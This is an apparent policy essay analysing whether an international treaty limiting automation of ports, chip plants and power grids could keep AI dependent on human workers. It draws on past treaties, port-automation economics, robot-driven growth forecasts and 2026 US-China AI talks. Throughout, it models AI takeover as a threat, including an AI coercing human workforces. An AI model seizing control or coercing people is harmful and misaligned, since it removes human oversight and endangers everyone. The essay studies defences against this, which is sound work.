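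The condition failed, and Britain was an obstacle as well as Japan. The British delegates abstained in 1905 on their government's instructions, and they were told not to sign in 1906 either (Hansard, 1906). Seven states then signed without Britain or Japan: Germany, France, Italy, Switzerland, Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. They had little export trade to lose. In the 1912–13 figures, the signatories among the leading exporters sold 65,000 cases, or about 4% of the total. The ban had only just taken effect, so it may have reduced their share a little.

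The treaty reproduced in the UK government's *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909) required each member to prohibit the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. It had no minimum-participation clause and no penalty, and members could leave on a year's notice after the first five years. The ban on manufacture addressed the practice of countries like Sweden, which did not allow the matches at home but let factories make them for export. A treaty that restricted only the use of automated cranes and robots would leave the same gap, because countries could still make them for export.

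The import ban protected manufacturers in their home markets even if other countries stayed outside the convention. This may be why Britain could join in December 1908, while Japan was still out. The ban also put pressure on exporters. Da Silva Lopes and Tomita report that when India prohibited the sale of "sulfur matches", some Japanese factories changed what they made for the Indian market. They don't say whether these matches contained white phosphorus. One of their sources dates from 1914, so the change may have begun before Japan joined the convention, but this is weak evidence that import bans led Japan to join.

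Countries were slow to join the treaty banning white phosphorus matches. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) counted ten ratifications before the First World War. After an international labour conference recommended the treaty in 1919, another 13 countries joined, including Japan, India and China. Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, dates Belgium's accession to 1922, 27 years after Belgian manufacturers asked for a ban. Argentina and Chile joined in 1936. The United States never joined, but in 1912 Congress taxed the matches so heavily that companies stopped making them.

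The treaty was also narrow, covering only matches. In 1926, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* described the same disease in the fireworks industry, which used the same poison. Similarly, if a treaty limited automation in ports and chip plants but not in warehouses, robots could keep spreading in warehouses.

The Berne Convention aimed to change how factories made matches, but customs officers did not have to visit factories because the phosphorus stayed in the match head and chemists soon had a quick test for it. This ease of detection is the main reason to doubt that the convention's success would carry over to automation.

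### What the statistics can and can't show

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a treaty from the circumstances that produced it. Harstad makes a similar complaint about climate agreements, of which the world has had essentially two. Statistical studies cover many more treaties. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues collected 224 of these studies and combined the results of 82.

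*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance usually achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or the power to expel a member. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

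That finding counts against a treaty that relies on inspections. But inspections should be enough only in an assurance game, so if most of the treaties in the sample dealt with prisoners' dilemmas, the finding is weak evidence about an automation limit under weakest-link risk.

One of the researchers told Nautilus that trade treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement procedures. Barrett argues that trade is different because it takes place between pairs of countries, so the injured country can retaliate against the offender alone. The United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to begin less than a year before a presidential election. The United States removed its steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Members of an automation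 treaty could single out an offender this way only through trade penalties.

The review also suggests that treaties do better when fewer countries negotiate them, perhaps because large groups weaken the terms to satisfy everyone. In the Nautilus interview, the researcher gave fewer than five countries as a rough guide. That would suit a treaty among the few states that could house a complete industrial base for AI. But small groups might do better only because their members already agree.

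All these comparisons have a selection problem, because governments choose which treaties to sign. Suppose ten of 20 states have nothing worth automating and sign an automation limit, while the other ten stay out and automate. The treaty would look completely effective because no member automated, even though it had changed nothing. A study that counted Russia and Ukraine among Kyoto's successes would overstate that treaty's effect in the same way.

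The result on enforcement could overstate how useful sanctions are if governments accept them mainly when they expect to comply easily, or understate it if governments insist on them where cheating is most tempting. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think the negotiations themselves may influence governments, but governments may also sign when they are about to change their behaviour anyway.

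Some governments sign treaties because signing is useful and has few drawbacks for them. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it for the diplomatic credit. A state could sign an automation limit to slow down its rivals, then automate a control room that nobody was likely to inspect.

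### Which case an automation limit resembles

The Kyoto Protocol covered six kinds of greenhouse gas in one agreement. Barrett argues that this made the whole treaty as hard to enforce as its hardest part, and he would have preferred separate agreements for different gases and industries. A treaty limiting automation would cover industries that differ at least as much, and each poses an enforcement problem similar to that of a different past treaty.

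| | What inspectors can check | Alternative to the banned practice | Who has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berne | The match head | A safe match, under 5% dearer | Match factories in many countries |
| Montreal | The chemicals and products containing them | Substitutes at modest cost | A fairly small number of chemical companies |
| MARPOL | The ship, whenever it docks | Separate ballast tanks | Shipowners everywhere |
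| Kyoto | National totals, years later | Costly changes in most industries | Almost everyone |
| Automation limit on ports | Cranes, cabs and staff | Crane operators | Thousands of terminals |
| Automation limit on chip plants | Machines inside secretive buildings | Technicians for repair and adjustment | A few companies |
| Automation limit on power grids | Control software | Control-room staff | Grid operators in every country |

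Ports most resemble the match industry. Operators who would accept a limit if their competitors did are in the same position as the Belgian manufacturers, and the equipment is easy to see. But a port limit has no product that customs officers can test, so it would need a rule like MARPOL's that made loss of access to members' ports the penalty. The extra cost of human labour would also have to be close to the 5% difference between the two kinds of match, and that depends on how much operators gain from automation.

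Chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, and similar concentration among CFC producers helped the Montreal Protocol. Treaty members could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines that outsiders can't get elsewhere. But CFC makers had a new product to sell when they gave up the old one. A chip company that kept its technicians instead of automating their work would have higher costs and still sell the same chips, so it would have less reason to support the treaty than CFC makers had.

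A treaty limiting the automation of power grids would look more like Kyoto. Countries generate most of their own electricity, so there is little trade to restrict, and inspectors would have to examine software that governments want to keep secret. The temptation to cheat is smaller, though, because grids in different countries rarely compete for the same customers.

If one treaty covered all of these, the grids would probably be its weakest part, and it would end up looking like Kyoto. A treaty on ports alone would be more likely to last, but it would do less to keep AI dependent on people, since an AI that ran the chip plants, mines and power stations could probably manage with human dockworkers for some time.

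Once everyone had to use substitutes for white phosphorus in matches and CFCs in refrigerators, companies had little to gain by going back. No part of an automation limit would have this advantage. The substitute for an automated crane is a person, so if AI and robots keep getting cheaper, the gain from defecting will grow every year. A penalty that deterred states when they signed might be too small ten years later.

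The Montreal Protocol could cope with some change of this kind because its members adjusted or amended it seven times in its first 11 years. They also phased out CFCs in developed countries within about eight years of signing. An automation treaty that moved that fast could be in place before self-sufficient AI arrived, even if Cotra's forecast of ten years is right. A treaty that spread as slowly as the Berne Convention would be useful only if Lee's forecast of 50 years is closer to the truth.

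## What automating infrastructure has gained its operators

A state's temptation to break a limit on automation depends on how much it would gain by automating. It would keep some of that gain even if every other state automated too, such as the wages its ports no longer pay. The rest is the rivalry transfer, such as the ships its ports win from neighbours that kept their crane operators. Container terminals offer the best evidence because they have been automating since 1993, when the first automated one opened in Rotterdam. Their gains so far have been modest, and some terminals may have lost money by automating. The gains could become enormous, according to forecasts of an economy run by robots.

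### What ports save and what they spend

Dock labour can make up as much as half of a conventional terminal's operating costs, so operators could save a lot by automating. *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2023) surveyed managers at 32 of the world's 62 working automated terminals. All reported that handling a container had become cheaper, and all but one reported savings on labour. On average, though, the benefit was smaller than they had expected. The managers rated each benefit from 0 to 7, so the survey doesn't measure how much money they saved, and those who had chosen to automate may have wanted to see it as a success.

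Seven terminals saved only a little on labour, and six of these were semi-automated and in the United States or Europe. A terminal saves on wages only if it can employ fewer people, and a few operators told GAO that their union contracts made this difficult.

The machines are also expensive. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal would need operating expenses 25% below a conventional terminal's to justify the investment (quoted in King 2019). Knatz and colleagues cite another McKinsey estimate, that automation could cut operating expenses by 25 to 55%, so a saving at the bottom of that range would only just justify the investment. According to McKinsey's *The future of automated ports*, some automated ports were earning up to one percentage point less on their capital than the industry norm of about 8%.

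A few US ports and operators told GAO that recovering the cost of automated cranes and vehicles could take 10 to 20 years or more, and that the equipment would be wearing out by then. One of GAO's interviewees thought a terminal needed to handle at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU (standard 20-foot containers) a year to earn a return on automation. Most US container ports handle less than that, so a ban on automated cranes would probably cost them nothing at today's prices.

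In The Loadstar's *The paradoxes of port productivity*, an unnamed consultant says that the payback from automation has hardly changed in ten years, and that terminals automate because they worry about finding workers in future. If so, a limit on automation would do the most harm in countries with shrinking workforces, where terminals might have no one to operate the equipment they couldn't automate.

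At the end of 2021, Knatz and colleagues counted 63 automated or partly automated terminals, out of about 1,300 worldwide. Unions have resisted some projects, but if automation had been very profitable, it would probably have spread further in 28 years.

None of these terminals runs entirely without people. *Container Port Automation*, a 2021 study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, found that no terminal had fully automated its quay cranes, according to Freight News. Knatz and colleagues call 18 terminals fully automated, by which they mean that machines carry containers from the quay and stack them in the yard. People still lash the containers to the ships. The terminals' record therefore can't show what an operator would gain by removing the last workers.

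### Slower cranes and steadier work

The International Transport Forum also found that automated terminals were no more productive than conventional ones. A port's size, location, organisation and specialisation mattered more. According to Lloyd's List's *Benefits of terminal automation questioned*, the forum's study found productivity gains only at terminals that serve inland customers and have consistent volumes.

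Individual terminals have had similar trouble. TraPac in Los Angeles planned for its quay cranes to make 27 moves an hour. They made only 20 at first, though the company expected more equipment to help. APM Terminals said its automated terminal in Rotterdam was less productive than its older conventional one there because the new site was too small. Two operators told GAO their automated equipment was still slower after several years. Knatz and colleagues also cite a McKinsey finding that a sample of automated ports was 7 to 15% less productive than conventional ones.

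The machines work best when nothing unusual happens. Rain or fog can obscure a camera's view even when a person in the cab could still see, and an open-top container may stop the system until someone steps in.

More recent evidence points the same way but is weak. Tsagkaris and Moschovou (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals*, scored the efficiency of 20 Mediterranean ports from 0 to 1 by comparing the containers they handled with their land, berths and equipment. Ports that were one standard deviation more automated scored 0.04 to 0.08 lower, depending on the model, while ports that handled more containers per ship scored higher. But their measure of automation also counted digital systems and research projects, and they warn that the association they found does not establish causation.

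According to an employer-commissioned study reported in the trade journal AJOT, two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach handled far more containers per acre than conventional terminals did during the supply-chain crisis of 2020 to 2022. Automated terminals can do this even with slow cranes, because their equipment can stack containers closer together. A port with no room to expand might therefore gain a good deal from automation.

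Automation also makes work steadier and safer. McKinsey found that performance became more predictable and that shift changes caused fewer interruptions. One operator told GAO that its terminal had two or three injuries a month before it adopted automated gantry cranes, and none in the months since. Managers surveyed by Knatz and colleagues rated safety as both their main reason for automating and the greatest benefit. A country would keep the safety benefit whatever its rivals did, but it could get much of it without breaking an automation limit if the limit allowed people to run cranes from an office, away from heavy equipment.

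Most of the people GAO interviewed said that software for tracking containers and checking in trucks had improved performance, but they disagreed about whether automated cranes had. Under a treaty that restricted only cranes and vehicles, operators would lose the least certain part of the gain.

### One crane operator and one rival port

The direct gain from automation might be small. Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that a crane operator costs $100 an hour and moves 25 containers an hour, or $4 per container, and that an automated system does the same work for $1 per container. A port that handles a million containers a year would save $3 million a year by automating the work.

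This saving is easy to lose if the machine is slower. Suppose a ship costs $3,000 an hour in port and five cranes serve it. At 25 moves an hour each, the cranes handle 125 containers an hour, so the ship's time costs $24 per container. At 20 moves an hour, it costs $30. The extra $6 is twice what the port saved on the operator. In this example, automation saves money only if the cranes lose less than about 11% of their speed, and McKinsey's range of 7 to 15% includes losses both above and below that threshold.

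Now suppose the automated crane is as fast as the human one, and the port competes with another of the same size across a border. The first port keeps its fees the same and attracts ships by working through the night. Each container it wins is worth about $50. The table shows how much it gains if it automates and the other port does not.

| Share of the other port's traffic that moves | Kept even if both automate | Taken from the other port | Total gain |
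|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $0 | $3 million |
| 2% | $3 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| 6% | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| 20% | $3 million | $10 million | $13 million |

If the port wins more than 6% of its rival's traffic, most of the temptation comes from rivalry. In the 20-state example with a rivalry transfer of 1, the state that automates alone gains 5 directly and takes 19 from its rivals. The port would have to win about 23% of its rival's traffic for its gains to have the same ratio.

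Such a large shift seems unlikely for ports whose containers come from nearby factories. It is more plausible for transshipment ports, where containers move between ships that could meet elsewhere. Officials in Singapore told GAO that the port's large share of transshipment was a key consideration in their decision to automate. But Knatz and colleagues found no strong relationship between transshipment and automation, which suggests that ports in general did not automate mainly to win this kind of traffic.

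The port might not keep its $3 million either. If it cut its fees by $2 per container to attract ships, and the other port automated and did the same, each would keep $1 per container and their customers would get the other $2. Whether that benefited the country would depend on where the customers were.

A government also has to count the people who lose their jobs. The $4 the port saves was a crane operator's income, so the country gains only what that person can produce elsewhere. According to SupplyChainBrain, a study commissioned by the dockworkers' union found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach eliminated nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs, or at most 650. Such losses are hard to isolate because simultaneous changes in trade may affect jobs more than automation does (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

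### Ships, railways, power grids and chip plants

In other kinds of infrastructure, wages are probably a smaller share of costs than in ports. The most an operator can save on wages is the amount it now pays in wages. The inputs in this table are again illustrative, and show only how to calculate that limit.

| | Inputs | Most that automation could save on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Container ship | A crew costing $8,000 a day, a 30-day voyage and 10,000 containers | $24 per container |
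| Freight train | Two people costing $60 an hour each, a 20-hour trip and 200 containers | $12 per container |
| Grid control room | Staff costing $9 million a year and 3 million customers | $3 per customer a year |
| Chip plant | Staff costing $450 million a year and equipment costing $4 billion a year | About 10% of the two costs combined |

A ship's crew also repairs the ship at sea. If the ship costs $3,000 an hour and a breakdown that a crew could have fixed delays it by a day, the delay costs the same as nine days of the crew's wages. Shipowners therefore have more reason to reduce their crews than to eliminate them.

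Cutting a train's crew from two people to one would save $6 per container, and removing the last person would save another $6. Railways can run trains without drivers where they control the whole line, as the mining company Rio Tinto does with its ore trains in Western Australia. A line with road crossings and passenger trains would be harder to automate.

Automating a grid's control room further would save little labour, and hiring another controller would not produce more electricity. Faster or more reliable control would tempt operators to automate, as would robots that could build and repair power lines.

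Idle machines cost a chip plant so much that wage savings understate what it could gain from robots. In this example, robots that repaired equipment quickly enough to keep it running 1% more of the time would be worth about $40 million a year, as much as cutting the staff by 9%. If a country can't find enough trained technicians to open a plant at all, robots could be worth far more than the wages they save. The gain from defecting may therefore be larger for chip plants than for ports, which is unfortunate because chip plants matter more to keeping AI dependent on people.

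### If robots could do all the work

These gains come from machines that still need people when something goes wrong. If AI could handle those problems too, the whole economy might grow much faster. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He starts from US government data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and machines each one has. In his model, he replaces all the workers with robots and computer chips, and adds the cost of making these. He calculates that if these industries reinvested everything they made, their output could double at most roughly once a year with today's production methods.

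The result is so high because robots would be cheap compared with the labour they replaced. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces a worker paid $30 an hour, works around the clock, and pays for itself in six weeks. Port operators expect automation to take 10 to 20 years to pay for itself.

His longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, tests how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Allowing for construction delays and more expensive mining and energy, output doubles in nine months to 1.2 years. If people consume part of it, doubling takes about 1.2 to 2.2 years. A later part of the series allows production methods to change and puts the doubling time at four to eight months, before accounting for consumption. Forethought also estimates that the number of robots would initially double in about a year, and eventually in days or weeks, but stresses how uncertain this is. The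 most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

All these forecasts assume AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost, and can control machines equally well. The port record shows how much can go wrong before a working machine becomes profitable, but it doesn't refute the forecasts, because today's cranes lack AI that capable. If robots broke down as often as Lee expects, maintenance would use up much of their output. Binder thinks total production would take several years to double at first, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make them quickly.

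Once growth was under way, a country that held back from automating would soon be far behind. The next table shows how many times larger an automating state's output would become than a restrained state's, if both started at the same size and the restrained state did not grow.

| Years of robot-driven growth | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 1.9 times |
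| 5 | 32 times | 4.8 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 23 times |

Binder points out that military power still depends on industrial capacity, so rivalry would no longer be mainly about which port ships choose. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. If other economies did not grow, a country with a tenth of world output would have to grow nine-fold to match them, which takes just over three doublings.

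### Why a narrow limit would stay cheap for longer

Limiting automation need not mean giving up all this growth. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers, because workers from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. He uses this argument to cast doubt on the idea that a few hard-to-automate tasks would prevent explosive growth. It also implies that a treaty could reserve some tasks for people for several years with little loss of growth.

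| Tasks reserved for people | Growth before workers run out | Time, if output doubles every year | Time, if it doubles every 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2-fold | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 1 in 5 | 5-fold | 2.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 4.3 years | 9.5 years |
| 1 in 100 | 100-fold | 6.6 years | 14.6 years |

These times are optimistic because they assume that an accountant can become a chip-plant technician and that each reserved task takes the same amount of labour. Narrowing the limit also reduces its safety benefit. If the treaty reserved one task in 20, an AI that had taken over and was content with today's output would need only a twentieth of today's workers. If today's workforce were 40 million, for illustration, the AI would need 2 million, which is still a lot of people to coerce.

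Restrained states could also benefit from the first stage of growth that Forethought describes, in which AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them. Forethought guesses that this could raise output about ten-fold, partly because average workers would perform more like the best ones and partly because people would move from office jobs to physical work. An automation limit would allow all of this, but workers would get used to taking orders from AI, as in the takeover without robots that Lee describes.

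### Whether an early promise would last

Most ports have little to gain from automated cranes today, so their governments could accept a limit now and give up almost nothing. Accepting one would be much harder after robots had become profitable and companies had bought them. This is a good argument for early agreement, but the agreement would then have to last as the temptation to automate grew.

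A treaty might do some good even if it failed later. If it had kept the number of robots at an eighth of what it would otherwise have been, a state that broke out would need three more doublings to reach the same number, or about three years at one doubling a year. The other members would have that much longer to notice and respond, but they would be short of robots too. In an economy that doubles every year, a state with a two-year head start produces four times as much as the others, however low the starting point, so the first state to leave would still get a large lead.

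Threats of punishment would deter states less once they expected the treaty to end. If everyone knew the year in which the gains from automating would become irresistible, no state would fear punishment after that year, so each would have a reason to automate just before it. The others could foresee this and automate earlier still, and by the same reasoning cooperation could collapse at once. If nobody knew the year, the chance that the treaty would soon end would lead states to give less weight to future punishment. The scheme in which eight states punish a defector requires a discount factor of at least about 0.92. A state that discounted the future by 5% a year would fall below that if it saw more than about a 3.5% chance each year that the treaty would end.

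An assurance game doesn't unravel in this way, because it doesn't rely on punishment. But the game itself may change. Take the gain of 24 and the takeover loss of 200 from the weakest-link version of the 20-state example, and suppose that the gain doubles every year and that a takeover would wipe it out. A state that trusts all the others then keeps to the limit only if it thinks its own defection would make a takeover at least this likely:

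| Years after the gain begins to double | If a takeover costs 200 | If a takeover costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1% |
| 1 | 19% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 9% |
| 5 | 79% | 28% |

A government that put the chance at 15% and the loss at 200 would sign willingly but want to leave within seven months, without having changed its mind about the danger. If it put the loss at 2,000, it would want to stay for almost four years.

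The members could postpone this by applying the limit to fewer tasks as the gains grew, for example one in 20 instead of one in five. Output could then reach four times the level it otherwise would before workers ran out, a delay of two years if output doubles annually. The members would have to agree on the schedule at the start, since a state that expected the limit to stay strict might leave before the first revision.

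Binder doubts that any agreement would last. He argues that a fully automated economy could develop almost anywhere, so even if the United States and China held back, they would have to stop every other country from getting the robots. "The temptation would never fade", he writes. If he is right, a treaty among the few states that could now house a complete industrial base would have to keep adding members as others became able to build one. Each new member would have to fear a takeover enough to give up far more than the founders did when they signed.

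## What experts, the public and governments believe about the risk

As the gains from automation grow, governments will want to keep a limit only if they greatly fear a takeover and believe that the others do too. In an assurance game, full restraint and full automation are both equilibria, and these beliefs determine which one results. Two groups of states with the same ports, robots and danger could therefore end up with opposite outcomes because only one group's members trusted each other.

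The political scientist Robert Jervis applied this reasoning to arms races in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He expected cooperation to be easier when a state loses less if the other side fails to cooperate. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it, so one government trusts another if it thinks the other is also playing an assurance game.

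### How much trust a state needs

The 60% confidence that a state needs in the weakest-link version of the 20-state example, with a rivalry transfer of 1, comes from weighing two outcomes. Restraint is worth 16 more than automating if all 19 others hold back, and 24 less if any of them automates. If *p* is the chance that they all hold back, the state should do so too when

16*p* > 24(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 24/40, or 60%.

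If the others decide independently and the state is equally sure of each, it needs about 97% confidence in each one (0.6 to the power of 1/19). The next table shows the confidence needed with fewer states if the loss from a takeover stays the same.

| Number of states | Gain from automating, before counting the risk | Confidence needed that all the others will hold back | Confidence needed in each |
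|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 60% | 97% |
| 10 | 14 | 35% | 89% |
| 5 | 9 | 22.5% | 69% |
| 3 | 7 | 17.5% | 42% |
| 2 | 6 | 15% | 15% |

The improvement comes partly from having fewer governments to worry about, but more from having fewer rivals to take trade from. If five states could still gain 24 each by automating, each would need to be 88% sure that each of the others would comply.

Real governments watch one another, which could help. If 18 smaller states were certain to keep to the limit as long as the United States and China both did, each would have to judge only those two, and 77% confidence in each of them would be enough.

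A treaty that every government wants can also fail because of what governments believe about one another's beliefs. Suppose there are 20 governments, and each thinks there is a 97% chance that any other fears a takeover enough to keep to the limit if everyone else does. Each then sees only a 56% chance that all 19 others fear it that much, which is too low for it to risk keeping to the limit, so it automates. The chance that all 20 fear a takeover that much is 54%, so more often than not, all 20 would want the limit and still abandon it. Even a government that learned that the other 19 wanted the limit might not be reassured, unless it knew that they had learned the same about one another.

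### What AI researchers expect

Roussel and colleagues based the 15% chance of catastrophe in their race model on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51.4% thought there was at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as extinction or permanent loss of control, depending on how the question was worded. The median forecast for extinction alone is often about 5%. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome at 31%, but that could include harms much less severe than a takeover.

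The 15% is therefore a judgement, not an average of the answers. If half of researchers put the risk at 10% or more and half put it lower, a government can choose which half to believe. Suppose a government in the 20-state example, with a rivalry transfer of 1, puts its loss from a takeover at 200. It is in an assurance game if it expects the first automated state to raise the risk by 15 percentage points, but in a prisoners' dilemma if it expects 5 points. At 5 points, the loss would have to be above 480 for the government to be in an assurance game. The surveys also covered the risk from AI in general, but an automation limit could prevent only the part that depends on infrastructure.

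In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than them, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. All four companies have kept building more capable systems. Their leaders may still be sincere, because a company that feared AI but didn't trust its rivals would do the same.

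### What the public fears and what it would pay

Most of the polls that Roussel and colleagues cite are a few years old, and they surveyed only Americans. In 2023, 43% told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, and 61% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity. The second question is broader, and someone worried only about fake news could reasonably have said yes. In 2025, a Future of Life Institute poll found that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it would be useful for a pollster with no position on the issue to ask the same question.

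Roussel and colleagues say that the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64%. The poll supports the general impression that Americans are uneasy, but people can believe a technology is risky without wanting to stop it. In 2023, about 60% supported a six-month pause in AI development, which is closer to accepting a sacrifice, though most respondents would hardly have noticed such a pause.

How much people minded the cost of an automation limit might depend on when they had to pay it. In the earlier port example, a human crane operator added $3 to the cost of moving a container, which is less than a tenth of a cent for each of the 5,000 items inside. Voters would probably accept this for much weaker reasons than fear of a takeover. Giving up an economy that doubled every year or two would be a much greater loss, and a government can't learn whether people would accept it by asking them a general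 question about whether AI is dangerous.

Voters sometimes turn investment away. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that, at the midterm elections, voters from both parties showed they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. But the complaints it mentions are about noise and the environment, so a politician could win votes by blocking a data centre without learning whether the same voters would pay to keep human workers in chip plants.

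President Trump said after his November trip to China that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. A limit on today's port cranes would cost far less than that, but a limit that held back general-purpose robots might cost more.

### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see AI as more dangerous. They point to President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year, and the safety institutes that followed. But the 2024 election weakened this evidence, because Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025.

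The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

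Trump also said, around the time of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), that the United States would not be putting on brakes. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he expects the United States and China to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command.

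Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said on the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. The day after the meeting, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ calls this a new move for him and says nobody has given any details.

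Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without a person involved. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI makes it easier for him to approve AI safety talks with China. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. He thought the September summit might already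 have achieved about as much as the relationship allowed, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports.

### Human control in one agreement, ports in another

None of these announcements includes a commitment by either country to keep people running its ports, power grids or chip plants. The military understanding comes closest to an automation limit because it reserves a decision for people, but an automation limit would have to reserve work that stops when people stop doing it. A commander could comply with the understanding by approving whatever the software recommended, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

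*Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) describes the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November 2026. The signatories promise to protect ports, transport networks and energy systems, and to cooperate in enforcing rules against "undue access, influence, or control". They seem concerned about hostile foreign actors rather than AI itself, so the declaration would apparently allow a port run entirely by an ally's software. One proposed working group would cover AI adoption in key sectors, which could lead to more automation.

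The declaration still shows that ten governments can treat ports, power and chips as a single security problem. One of them is Singapore, which has automated its own port. China is not in the group, and its foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, are also absent. If every country's takeover risk depends on the least protected country, an automation limit among these ten would protect nobody while China automated.

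Discussions of the incident channel have also raised the possibility that AI might damage infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. An automation treaty would need a similar way to deal with false alarms. Suppose a state is 95% sure that the other 19 are all complying, and its intelligence service would report a violation 90% of the time if there had been one and 5% of the time if there had not. A single report then lowers the state's confidence to 51%. That is below the 60% it needs, so it automates, even though it is still more likely than not that nobody has cheated.

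A channel for the accused state to explain itself quickly might prevent this. The state would also need a way to prove its innocence, such as letting inspectors visit the port in question the same week. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that even for AI incidents, each government would first have to make its own companies report them, and the two governments would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

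### When one power sees a dilemma and the other an assurance game

Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for super intelligence. A leader who believes this, and thinks the technology is almost completely good, might well see an automation limit as a prisoners' dilemma. Xi's call to keep AI under human control would suit a government that saw the limit as an assurance game. These are only guesses, because neither man was talking about automated ports, but governments could easily disagree in this way.

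In the weakest-link version of the 20-state example, the loss a government expects from a takeover determines which game it believes it is playing. Its gain from defecting is 24 minus one-fifth of that loss.

| Loss the government expects | Gain from defecting | Confidence it needs that all 19 others will hold back | Confidence it needs in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | It automates anyway | It automates anyway |
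| 100 | 4 | It automates anyway | It automates anyway |
| 150 | −6 | 80% | 99% |
| 200 | −16 | 60% | 97% |
| 400 | −56 | 30% | 94% |
| 2,400 | −456 | 5% | 85% |

Suppose one power expects a loss of 100 and the other 19 states expect 200. The sceptical power automates regardless of what the others do. The others know this, so they automate too. Each state ends up with a payoff of 5, though the sceptic would have got 20 if all the states had kept to the limit. The result would be the same if the other 19 expected a larger loss.

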